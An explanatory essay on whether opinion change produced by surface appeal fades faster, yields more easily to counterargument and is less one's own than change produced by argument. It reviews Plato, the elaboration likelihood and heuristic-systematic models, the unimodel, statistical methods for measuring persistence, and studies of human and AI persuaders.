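# Does persuasion by surface appeal last? Persistence, resistance to counterargument, and ownership of changed opinions

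## The claim that surface appeal changes opinion only briefly

Persuasion changes a person's attitude, which psychologists define as an overall evaluation of a thing, a person or a policy. A message can persuade because the audience weighs its reasons, or through surface appeal, such as a likeable speaker, a fluent style, the audience's mood at the time or the mere number of points made. A long tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that surface appeal works quickly, but that the new opinion soon fades or gives way to an objection, and was never quite the person's own. Whether this is true matters in practice now that developers can generate large amounts of text with AI and keep whatever has the strongest immediate effect on readers' opinions.

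Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars entering the centre. Ruth, a resident, hears a speech in favour of it at a rally. The speaker is warm and funny, the crowd is enthusiastic, and Ruth goes home a supporter, though she could not repeat much of the argument. Colin, another resident, reads a long article about the charge. He checks its figures on traffic and bus fares, worries about the cost to shift workers, decides that the exemptions deal with that, and ends up a supporter too. If a pollster asks them the next morning to rate the charge from 0 to 100, both answer 70, up from the 50 they would have given a week earlier.

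Those numbers do not distinguish Ruth from Colin. The traditional view is that they differ all the same, and one can set it out as an argument in five steps:

1. Surface appeal moves opinion quickly.
2. Opinions that people form this way fade sooner than opinions they form by weighing arguments (the persistence claim).
3. Such opinions yield more easily when the person meets a counterargument (the resistance claim).
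4. Such opinions are less the person's own (the ownership claim).
5. Therefore text that developers select for its immediate appeal will produce fragile and inauthentic changes of opinion.

These claims are logically independent, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest. Persistence is how much of a change remains after time has passed without a direct challenge, and resistance is how much remains after a challenge. Ruth might support the charge for ten years because nobody around her questions it, then drop her support as soon as someone does. Colin might be able to answer every objection his neighbours raise this week, but become indifferent again by the summer because he has no further reason to think about traffic.

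Research on advertising has found something like Ruth's case. Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994) compared strategies for repeating and varying an advertisement. The resulting attitudes looked equally favourable, lasting and confident, but the strategies differed in how well people resisted a later attack on those attitudes, a difference that a follow-up survey alone would not have shown.

Ownership is even less closely tied to durability. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may hold its doctrines for life and have a reply to every objection, yet many people would hesitate to call those beliefs her own. Or suppose that on Thursday Colin meets an economist who shows him that the traffic figures were wrong, and he changes his mind. His support lasted four days and he gave it up at the first serious counterargument, but it was his own the whole time. One hopes that a person who thinks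 for himself will yield to a good objection. So a test of ownership has to rest on something other than durability, such as whether the person still endorses the opinion after learning how it came about.

The claims about persistence, resistance and ownership are comparative. Most changes of opinion probably shrink with time whatever their cause, so Ruth's enthusiasm must fade faster than Colin's to support the argument. Even if the first four claims are true, selecting text for its immediate effect produces fragile opinions only if that selection favours surface appeal over argument. If the text that moves readers most at first also gives them a lot to think about, the conclusion does not follow.

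### From Plato to the laboratory

Plato supplied most of the ideas behind this claim. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, what his art is for, and Gorgias answers that it is for persuading juries and assemblies. Socrates points out that a teacher of arithmetic persuades people too. He then gets Gorgias to agree that learning something differs from merely believing it, because only beliefs can be false. Persuasion can therefore produce either knowledge or mere belief, and Gorgias concedes that rhetoric in the law courts produces only belief. Socrates adds that a speaker could hardly teach such a crowd about such important matters in a short time.

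A little later Gorgias defends rhetoric with an example. He says he used to visit patients with his brother and other doctors, and when a doctor could not get a patient to accept medicine or surgery, Gorgias persuaded him. This case is awkward for a critic of rhetoric because the patient's new belief was presumably true and did him good, though he did not understand why it was true. Socrates does not discuss in that exchange whether such a belief lasts.

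Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924) discusses how long opinions last. Socrates remarks that a man who has the right opinion about the road to Larisa, but has never walked it, guides travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend could move and ran off unless fastened. True opinions are fine while they stay, he says, but they "run away out of the human soul" until one fastens them with "causal reasoning". In the plainer translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, an MIT philosophy course handout, one ties them down with "an account of the reason why".

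Plato does not join the two dialogues' ideas in these passages, but together they come close to the modern claim: speeches leave belief without reasons, and belief without reasons does not last. The *Meno* passage concerns true opinions from any source, including lucky guesses. Its image of opinions running away could cover forgetting as well as losing an argument, so it does not separate persistence from resistance to counterargument. Socrates also admits that he is conjecturing, and insists only that knowledge and right opinion differ.

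The version of this claim that psychologists test comes from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They open with New Year's Day 1986, when Ronald Reagan spoke on Soviet television and Mikhail Gorbachev on American television. They ask whether the effect of such messages would depend on their substance or on the speakers' demeanour, and whether any change would last. Their model, they write, "began in our attempts to account for the differential persistence" of attitude change. The same problem appears in the title of Petty's 1977 dissertation at Ohio State University, *A cognitive response analysis of the temporal persistence of attitude changes*.

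Earlier experiments on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert source, for example, sometimes raised agreement, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Reviewing the work on persistence, Petty and Cacioppo concluded that the findings fitted two "routes to persuasion", one through careful thought about the merits of a case and one through a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, and that change through careful thought seemed to last longer. The last of their seven postulates is that attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments will persist longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterpersuasion more than changes that come mostly from cues. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, likewise write that change through cues can be "very powerful in the short term" but tends to be less enduring and less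 resistant to attack.

Both works qualify the claim with "mostly" and "tends to", so a single lasting opinion that began with a stirring speech would not refute it. The postulates do not include anything like the ownership claim, which is a philosophical one that a survey can inform but cannot settle alone.

### Measuring a change and its decay

Ruth's and Colin's cases cannot settle the question, because they picked their own speech and article, and Colin may be a steadier person. Researchers therefore take many people, randomly assign them different messages, and give a control group either nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the message, in steadiness and everything else, and statisticians can calculate how large the remaining chance differences are likely to be.

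Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The immediate effect is the difference in average agreement between the persuaded group and the control group right after the conversation. Researchers report it in percentage points, where one point is one step on the scale. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that a tenth of them moved by 100, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

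Other studies use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point effect is a d of 0.4. Readers can use d to compare studies with different scales, but the same 10-point effect gives a larger d in a sample whose answers vary less.

To measure persistence, researchers contact the same people again after weeks or months and repeat the question. The retention share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. Suppose that right after Ruth's rally a group of listeners averages 60 and a control group 50, an effect of 10 points. A month later the listeners average 56 and the control group 52, an effect of 4 points. Then:

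retention share = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

Without the control group, the listeners' fall from 60 to 56 would suggest that they had kept 6 of their 10 points. But the control group rose by 2 points over the same period, perhaps because of something in the news, and the listeners would presumably have risen with it anyway. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list the absence of an adequate control group first because answers can shift merely with time or as people get used to the task. As a real example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% of the immediate effect in one set of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42% in another, remained a month later.

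The numerator and denominator have to come from the same people, because some participants never return. If the listeners who came back had moved by only 8 points at the start, the right figure is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Dropout distorts the result more when it differs between groups. If the listeners who regretted their enthusiasm are the ones who skip the second survey, the speech's effect will seem to have lasted when it did not.

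Researchers usually check for bias from dropout by comparing dropout rates across groups. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, lost about 29% of its participants between the first attention check, which 870 people passed, and the analysis, which included 616. A test for differences between the conditions gave p = 0.064, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least that large 6.4% of the time. The paper reports this as no evidence of a problem. Technical trouble probably explains much of the loss, since 107 of the 254 who dropped out never opened the web application. Still, 0.064 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and even equal rates would not guarantee that the same kinds of people left each group. Hackenburg and colleagues went further in their follow-up, which reached 2,782 people from their attitude studies, a little over two thirds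 of the original participants. Return rates did not differ between those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage held when the researchers adjusted for uneven dropout.

Researchers call an effect statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. If the effect of Colin's article is still significant after a month and the effect of Ruth's speech is not, that doesn't show that the article's effect lasted better. Andrew Gelman (2005) explains why in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In his example, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10, and another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second clearly is not. But the difference between them is 15, which is barely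 larger than its own standard error of about 14.1 (the square root of 10² + 10²), so it could easily be due to chance.

The same mistake can occur when comparing results over time. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* describes a case in which two groups differ significantly right after a lesson (p = 0.037) but not later (p = 0.116), although a graph of the scores shows no apparent change in the gap between them. In a second case, neither test is significant, yet the gap appears to change on the graph. A single test of whether the gap changed, which statisticians call a test of the group-by-time interaction, avoids this error. The error is common even among professionals. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, a review of 200 articles whose titles announced such effects, found that 111 of them had tested each sex separately and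 treated the differing p-values as a difference between the sexes.

In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and was still statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was not. They also compared the two directly and found that the AI's remaining effect was significantly larger, by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) from 0.5 to 2.4. This doesn't show that the AI's effect faded more slowly, because an effect that starts out larger will leave more behind even if both shrink in proportion. If each had kept exactly 10%, the remaining effects would be about 1.3 and 0.7 points, and that gap of about 0.6 is also within the interval. The reported retention shares, 14% for AI and 5% for humans,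 are therefore compatible with equal rates of decay, and Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share.

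## How surface appeal differs from argument, and why thinking should make opinions last

If Petty and Cacioppo's seventh postulate is right, Colin's support for the car charge should last longer than Ruth's and stand up better to objections. That prediction depends on one account of when people think about a message and another of how thinking affects memory and confidence. Either account could be wrong even if the other is right. For example, some people might read more thoughtfully than others, as the model describes, but hold their new opinions for no longer.

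### When people think about a message

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their attitudes to be correct, because mistaken ones tend to harm them. But nobody has time to examine every message, so how much people engage in elaboration, or careful thought about information relevant to the issue, varies a great deal. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* they imagine a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary, or opposes it because he opposes any tax increase.

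How much people elaborate depends on motivation and ability, and they need both. They are more motivated when the issue affects them, when they are responsible for the decision, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Their ability depends on background knowledge, a message they can understand and freedom from distraction. If Colin had cared just as much about the charge but had been minding two small children while he read, he might have had to rely on whether he trusts the newspaper.

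In Petty and Cacioppo's model, a person who is motivated and able to think about a message works through its arguments. If his thoughts about them are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, and he stores those thoughts so that they come to mind more readily than his old ones, his attitude changes by the "central route". If any of these conditions is not met, his attitude can still shift by the "peripheral route", provided there is a cue, such as an attractive speaker. Without a cue, he keeps the attitude he had.

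These routes are the ends of a continuum from no thought to scrutiny of every argument. In between, arguments and cues both have some influence, and cues matter less as scrutiny increases. Ruth remembers one or two of the speaker's points, so she is probably in the lower half of the continuum but not at the very bottom.

Elaboration means evaluating the proposal itself, which is different from simply thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and uses it to judge each answer. The other has not studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom correct and that he has already marked "c" twice. He may be thinking hard, but not about the question. A listener who works out that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, and so is probably sincere, has also taken the peripheral route, because he has not evaluated the proposal.

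To test the model, researchers usually vary the arguments, a cue and the reader's stake in the issue separately. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates a message that went against their views. They varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, whether the source was an expert, and whether the issue affected the students personally. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students whom the issue affected, and the expertise of the source had more influence on the others.

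Two years later, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with an advertisement for a fictitious razor, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They told some of their 160 students that the razor would soon be on sale locally and that they could choose a razor to take home. The rest expected a different product as a gift. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among the students who expected to choose a razor, while sports celebrities had a larger advantage over ordinary citizens as endorsers among the rest.

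This design also lets researchers detect thinking without asking people about it. If strong and weak versions of a message have much the same effect, readers were probably not weighing the arguments. In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, as expected if it kept people from noticing the merits of the strong arguments and the faults of the weak ones.

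### How much thought is enough

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference. Readers who expected to discuss something else were influenced by likeability but not by the number of arguments. Chaiken called the careful way of reading systematic and the quick way heuristic, because the quick way relies on simple rules, or heuristics, learned from experience, such as "experts know best".

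Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is more explicit than Petty and Cacioppo's about when a person will stop thinking. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) assume that people prefer to use no more effort than they need, but also want a certain degree of confidence in each judgement, called the sufficiency threshold. People use quick rules first. If those leave them less confident than they want to be, they think systematically until they reach the threshold or run out of capacity.

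Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth wants to be only 50% sure about the car charge. The warm speaker and the cheering crowd bring her to 55%, so she has no reason to think further. Colin has to vote on the charge at a residents' meeting and wants to be 80% sure. The newspaper's reputation brings him only to 60%, so he starts checking the figures. Telling Ruth that she will have to defend her view could make her think more, because it would raise the confidence she wants. Lowering the confidence she has could have the same effect.

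Maheswaran and Chaiken found evidence for the second method. People who regarded their task as important thought systematically regardless of what they read, while those who regarded it as unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what the cue had led them to expect. Presumably the clash made the quick rule look unreliable, so they were no longer confident enough in a judgment based on it.

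The two models differ in scope. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, note Chaiken's argument that heuristic thinking differs from the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route is broader because it includes mere association, as when someone comes to like a proposal because he heard it over a pleasant lunch, without applying any rule. The models also differ on how cues and arguments combine. Petty and Cacioppo emphasise a trade-off, whereas in Chaiken's model quick rules and careful thought can add to each other, the thought can cancel the rule's effect, or the rule can bias the thought. But both models predict that opinions people reach through careful thought will last longer and resist challenge better.

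### What thinking does to an opinion

The explanation for this prediction starts with the thoughts readers add themselves. Colin's worry about shift workers and his conclusion that the exemptions deal with it may not have been in the article. Petty and Cacioppo care more about such thoughts than about how much of a message someone can repeat, because these thoughts connect the message to the person's other beliefs.

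To judge each argument, Colin has to recall what he knows about traffic, buses and his neighbours' working hours. He does this many times, each time rehearsing the relevant beliefs and strengthening the links between them. Ruth has to think of the charge only once, to attach a good feeling to it. She may consult only her beliefs about which speakers deserve trust, and none about traffic.

Easier recall should then help Colin's opinion persist in two ways. When a pollster calls in six months, he may go back over his reasons, and he will probably reach the same verdict because the same reasons come to mind. Or he may simply remember the verdict, which is also easier to recall after so much use. If a neighbour attacks the charge, he can draw on well-organised knowledge to answer. An opinion that comes readily to mind is also more likely to affect what he does, such as how he votes.

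Another mechanism is attitude certainty, or how sure a person is that the attitude is right. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that people become more confident when they notice they have thought hard about something, and that confident people are slower to give up an opinion under attack. This confidence depends on the perception of having thought hard, so someone who skimmed an article but believes they studied it might gain some of the same confidence without gaining any answers to objections.

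The mechanisms behind persistence and resistance could therefore work separately. Colin might forget all his reasons within a year and still remember that he is in favour, so his opinion would persist without much resistance to counterargument.

Petty and Cacioppo also limit the comparison to people who received the same message and changed their minds by the same amount, some through thought and some through a cue. They accept that cues can produce lasting opinions too, but expect this to take more repetition, which is why advertisers and political campaigns have to keep reminding people. The basis of an opinion can also change after the opinion has formed. If Ruth signs a petition for the charge, she has a personal stake in it and may start to read about traffic. She would then have reasons for her support, even though it began with a likeable speaker.

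### A list of reasons can be a cue

A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo shows that the difference between the peripheral and central routes is not simply the difference between smiling endorsers and reasons. Students read a case for requiring all final-year students at a university to pass a comprehensive exam. It contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all specious. Some of the students had reason to think the exam would affect them, and others did not.

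*Top 10 Reasons* quotes examples from both sets. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. One specious argument was that requiring graduate students but not undergraduates to take the exams was like racial discrimination.

The quality of the arguments made more difference to students whom the proposal would affect, while the number of arguments made more difference to the others. Wood and colleagues write that people who were apparently following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. They seem to have treated a longer list as a sign of a better case, a rule that Chaiken and Ledgerwood phrase as "argument length equals argument strength". The rule has some basis, since people with a good case often have more to say, but a writer can exploit it by adding bad reasons, as long as nobody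 reads them closely.

*Top 10 Reasons* points out that this line of research compared strong arguments with specious ones, not with fairly good ones. Most lists outside the laboratory probably mix a few good reasons with several mediocre ones, so the 1984 result is limited evidence of how people respond to them. It also has to be reconciled with Chaiken's experiment four years earlier, in which going from two arguments to six made the message more persuasive only to readers who had a stake in the topic. The extra arguments seem to have worked by giving careful readers more to think about. Perhaps the less involved readers ignored the number because the communicator's likeability offered them an even easier rule, but that is a guess. Whether the number of arguments acts as a cue therefore depends on more than the number itself.

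### Cases on the boundary

Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge the merits of something as they see them, and a cue as anything that sways a person without such a judgement. Whether something is an argument or a cue therefore depends on the reader as well as the message. They illustrate this with an advertisement for an invented cigarette brand that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to prefer it. An older smoker who worries about tar may study the list. A teenage smoker may care mostly about looking rugged, so the picture is relevant information for him. An older non-smoker just finds the scenery pleasant, and a teenage non-smoker may be impressed by the number of reasons.

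One way to tell an argument from a cue is to ask whether it would persuade equally well if it kept its appeal but lost its relevance. A charity's photograph of a starving child, for example, can be an argument for one belief and a cue for another. It is evidence that there is a famine, and a donor who doubted this has learned something. It is much weaker evidence that this charity gets food to the people who need it. If pity alone makes the donor think well of the charity, the photograph is a cue for that opinion, because a photograph from a different famine would have worked just as well.

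An expert's endorsement is harder to classify. Suppose that Ruth supports the charge because a transport economist does. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, the endorsement is a cue, because she has accepted the economist's judgement without forming her own. Calling it a cue is not a criticism. If the economist is competent and honest, the endorsement is evidence that the charge is a good idea, and Ruth may be wiser to defer than to attempt the calculation herself. But she will have nothing to say when a neighbour raises an objection that the economist never discussed.

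Some stylistic devices affect how much a listener thinks, without being arguments or cues themselves. "Would you let your own children breathe this air?" gives no information about the charge, but it may prompt an inattentive listener to think about the case for it. Whether he ends up in favour then depends on how good that case is. The same question might distract someone who was already working through the figures. If it provokes thought, the model predicts that the resulting opinion will be as durable as any other that comes from thought, even though a stylistic device prompted it.

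A fluent essay that gives no reasons may still persuade by more than surface appeal, because sympathetic readers may come up with their own reasons, and these self-generated thoughts are supposed to make an opinion last. Fluency can also help people follow a real argument. It should then make a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less so, because clear prose makes both strengths and flaws easier to see.

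The long list of facts that nobody checks may be the most important case, because AI-written persuasion often contains many factual claims. One reader might notice only how many there are, as the less involved students did in 1984. Another might take each claim as true, compare it with what he knows and draw conclusions. This second reader has elaborated, and Petty and Cacioppo would say he has changed his mind by the central route, even if half the facts are false. By their definition, an argument must seem relevant to the reader but need not be true.

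### Emotion as a cue, a reason and a bias

Emotion can play all of these roles. It acts as a cue when a feeling from one source carries over to something else, as when the theme music of a campaign commercial puts a viewer in a good mood and he comes to like the candidate. According to *Persuasion*, a short history of the field in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, researchers at first looked for a single process behind each variable's effect, and explained emotion's effect by classical conditioning, the learning of associations that Pavlov studied in dogs.

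Emotion can also be a reason for an opinion. Petty and Cacioppo accept that people can scrutinise their feelings as they do their beliefs, if they regard those feelings as central to the merits of the case. When someone is choosing a holiday or a film, how it will make them feel is most of what they need to know. If Ruth is frightened of cycling through the city centre, and the charge would reduce the traffic there, her fear is relevant to whether she should support it.

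Emotion can also bias thinking without replacing it. A cheerful reader may go through an argument carefully but find that favourable thoughts come to mind more easily than objections. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) summarises 1993 research on mood by Petty, Schumann, Richman and Strathman. When people were unlikely to think much, a good mood affected their attitudes directly. When they were likely to think a lot, it affected their attitudes by producing more positive thoughts about the message. In between, it reduced how much they thought.

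The model therefore implies that an emotional message has short-lived effects only when the emotion acts as a cue. If a feeling serves as a reason, or influences a long train of thought, the resulting opinion should have the same links and ease of recall as Colin's. A study that finds a lasting effect of an emotional speech contradicts the seventh postulate only if the audience did little thinking.

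### One process or two?

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argue that there is only a single route to persuasion. Their "unimodel" treats all persuasion as drawing a conclusion from evidence, with arguments and cues as different kinds of evidence. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be prohibited. One listener agrees because he already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited. Another agrees because he believes that experts' opinions are valid and knows that Dr Smith is an expert. Both listeners combine a general rule with a particular fact, so Kruglanski and Thompson see no reason to call the first inference central and the second peripheral.

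They still have to explain why so many experiments found that cues and arguments behave differently. They argue that earlier researchers varied the length and position of the information along with its type. In the 13 influential studies they examined, the cue came before the arguments in nine and alongside them in four, and it was nearly always shorter and easier to take in. A reader with no stake in an issue will read one line about the speaker and skip several paragraphs of reasoning, which would produce the standard result even if the mind treated cues and arguments in the same way.

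Kruglanski and Thompson report four experiments that separate these factors, all with students and the familiar proposal for a comprehensive exam. In one, a full-page résumé described the source as a specialist in either university curricula or physical education for young children. In another, students received no information about expertise. They read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately. Attitude scores could range from −4 to +4. The table gives the difference in average attitude between the expert and the inexpert source, or between strong and weak arguments.

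| What the researchers varied | Effect on students with a low stake | Effect on students with a high stake |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise of the source, in a one-page résumé | −0.53 | +1.17 |
| Strength of two one-sentence arguments | +1.27 | +0.20 |
| Strength of six longer arguments | +0.08 | +1.61 |

The long résumé mattered only to students with a high stake, as arguments usually do. The brief arguments acted more like cues. (The −0.53, +0.20 and +0.08 were not statistically significant.) In the remaining experiments, some students had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. This eliminated the expert source's advantage when the résumé was long, but not when the researchers cut it to about 50 words.

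Two-route theorists can reply that the résumé might have changed how the involved students interpreted the mix of strong and weak arguments that followed, a kind of bias these theorists had already described. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by asking the students to list the thoughts they had while reading. The long résumé had its effect through thoughts about the exam in general and new arguments the students came up with themselves, not through thoughts about the arguments in the message.

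Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that this was not central processing as the two-route researchers had measured it. They seem right about the measurement, but Petty and Cacioppo's definition of elaboration explicitly includes relevant thoughts that readers generate themselves. By that definition, the résumé made the students elaborate, which the model permits. The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "cue". Kruglanski and Thompson define a cue as information from outside the message's arguments, while Petty and Cacioppo define it by how it influences the reader and have always allowed one item to play different roles.

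The unimodel and Petty and Cacioppo's theory still differ on durability. In the unimodel, persistence and resistance depend on how deeply people process information, not on the type of information. If Ruth had spent an hour checking the transport economist's record and then deferred to the economist, the unimodel predicts that her opinion should last about as well as Colin's. Petty and Cacioppo would expect it to be weaker, because she spent the hour thinking about the economist and not the charge. Ruth was in fact carried along by a rally, and both theories predict that an opinion formed that way should be fragile. The unimodel is a problem mainly for anyone who hopes to tell whether a text's effects will last just by counting its arguments and appeals to authority.

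### Could any result refute the model?

Another complaint is that the elaboration likelihood model can explain any result. Petty and Briñol write that any feature of a source, message, recipient or context can influence attitudes through any of several processes. If an attractive speaker persuades people who aren't thinking about the message, researchers can call her looks a cue, and if she persuades people who are, they can say her looks served as an argument or biased people's thoughts.

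Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo ran a similar one with a shampoo advertisement. They expected the endorsers' good looks to matter less to students who had a stake in the product than to those who didn't, but looks mattered equally to both groups. They decided afterwards that the endorsers' hair had probably served as visible evidence that the shampoo worked. This is plausible, but one can nearly always find such an explanation after the event.

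The best answer to the charge is the razor experiment that Petty and colleagues ran next. They needed a cue that nobody could mistake for evidence, so they first checked that most people regarded an endorser's celebrity as irrelevant to the merits of a razor. The experiment then produced the pattern they had predicted. If celebrity had mattered just as much to the students who were choosing a razor, Petty and colleagues could not have used the explanation about hair. The model makes very few risky predictions unless researchers establish in advance how much people will think and what they regard as relevant.

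This matters for the seventh postulate because a defender of the model could explain any lasting opinion by saying that people must have thought about it. A fair test has to measure or manipulate the amount of thinking separately from how long the opinion lasts.

Researchers in this area define strong arguments as those that elicit mostly favourable thoughts from people who consider them carefully, and weak arguments as those that elicit mostly unfavourable ones. It is therefore almost true by definition that strong arguments persuade careful readers. But the definition doesn't imply that strong arguments have less of an advantage when readers are distracted or have no stake in the issue, so this circularity doesn't undermine the crossover results. Those results still don't show that careful readers can tell good reasoning from bad.

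The strong arguments may differ from the weak ones in something other than reasoning. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the usual materials confound argument strength with valence. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken explain that valence is how desirable a policy's promised effects are, and strength is how probable they are. When they varied the two separately, texts with strong valence were more persuasive.

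An involved student may thus prefer the "strong" case for an exam because it promises him more, not because it gives him better reasons to believe the promise. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes that many later experiments reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials, so the problem is probably widespread.

### Careful thought can be biased

The mechanisms by which thinking makes opinions last do not require the thinking to be good. Petty and Cacioppo note that their well-prepared exam student may still give the wrong answer. They also distinguish relatively objective elaboration, which follows the arguments wherever they lead, from biased elaboration, which favours one side. A couple comparing mortgages will probably think objectively, because they want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, but parents deciding whether their children are delinquents will probably be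 biased.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood trace such bias to people's motives. A person who wants to defend a cherished view will pay attention to information that supports it, think about it at length and remember it well. She can also apply quick rules selectively, trusting experts who agree with her and deciding that outsiders who disagree are unreliable. People who do this usually believe they are being open-minded.

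If Colin owned a bicycle shop near the city centre, he might read the same article just as closely, find every objection to the charge easy to answer, and form an opinion that has many connections, comes to mind quickly and leaves him very confident. According to the seventh postulate, that opinion should last for years and survive most arguments with his neighbours. It could also be mistaken, and his thinking would then make the mistake harder to correct.

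## Whether opinions changed with little thought fade sooner

To test the persistence claim, researchers need two groups whose opinions change by about the same amount, one mostly through thought and the other mostly through a cue, and must question both again later. The laboratory studies that come closest to this generally favour the claim. But the follow-ups came only days later, and several studies compared different kinds of people instead of varying how much similar people thought.

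### Two days and ten days

Chaiken's 1980 experiment did manipulate how much students thought about a message, by varying whether they expected to discuss its topic later. The message came from a likeable or unlikeable communicator and argued either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for dividing the university year into three terms. About ten days later, an experimenter who did not know which group each student belonged to phoned them, claimed to be running a campus opinion survey, and asked about both topics. The analysis included 183 of the 207 students who took part.

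The table shows how far these students had moved on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

| Students and communicator | Change right after reading | Change about ten days later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the topic, likeable | 2.48 | 2.78 | 112% |
| Expected to discuss the topic, unlikeable | 1.88 | 1.54 | 82% |
| Did not expect to, likeable | 2.59 | 1.65 | 64% |
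| Did not expect to, unlikeable | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |

Averaged over the two communicators, the involved students kept nearly all of their opinion change and the other students kept about 70%. The only statistically significant drop, from 2.59 to 1.65, was in the group that presumably relied most on liking the communicator. Chaiken also compared the changes over time directly and found that they depended on the combination of involvement and likeability (p < 0.05).

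Nearly all of the difference comes from the likeable communicator. With the unlikeable one, the uninvolved students kept a slightly larger share of their initial change, though their opinions had changed little to begin with. The involved students who read six arguments from the unlikeable communicator kept about two thirds of their change, which fell from 3.28 points at first to 2.15 at the follow-up. One would expect this group's change to last especially well, because its members had agreed despite the communicator. Each such group had only 20 to 26 students, so this may be chance, but the results that fit the theory come from groups of the same size.

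It is also unclear when the involved students did the thinking that mattered. They left the laboratory still expecting a discussion and had ten days to prepare for it. If they kept going over the topic during that time, their opinions may have lasted because of what they did after reading rather than how they read. Someone who came home from a rally and then had to defend the car charge at work might also keep going over the topic.

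Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), in *Personality and Persuasion*, compared people who were high and low in need for cognition, the trait of enjoying thought. An advertisement for a new consumer product persuaded both groups equally, but after two days the people low in need for cognition had lost more of the change. (The paper also has an experiment on resistance to counterargument.)

Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes*, used a similar design to study attitudes to immigrants. They gave 76 students in Madrid either a text on the benefits of South American immigration to Spain or an unrelated one about university swipe cards. The immigration text had seven strong arguments, a telling title and prestigious sources, so that even someone who skimmed it could find a reason to agree. On a nine-point scale, attitudes to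 the immigrants averaged 6.07 after this text and 5.03 after the other, and need for cognition made no detectable difference to the gap.

Two days later, need for cognition did make a difference. Among students well above average in it, those who had read about immigration were more favourable than the control group, even after adjusting for their first answers. Among students well below average, there was no significant difference. The two results differed significantly from each other (p = 0.003), so the comparison avoids the error Gelman warned about. The adjustment makes it impossible to calculate a retention share from the coefficients. The degrees of freedom imply that the first analysis covered 72 students and the second 59, a substantial loss for a two-day study.

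Neither of these experiments manipulated how much people thought. People who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or more education, or may answer questionnaires more carefully, and any of these could make their answers more stable. They may also keep thinking about a question after the experiment. The same doubt applies to *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, a field experiment that also found that need for cognition was related to persistence.

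In *Elaboration as a Determinant of Attitude Strength*, Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith (1995) reviewed studies that manipulated or measured how much people thought, and concluded that more elaboration makes attitudes last longer. Petty and Haugtvedt had produced much of that evidence themselves, and Petty also worked on the Madrid study. Chaiken's result is useful partly because it came from outside this group, although Chaiken's model makes the same prediction.

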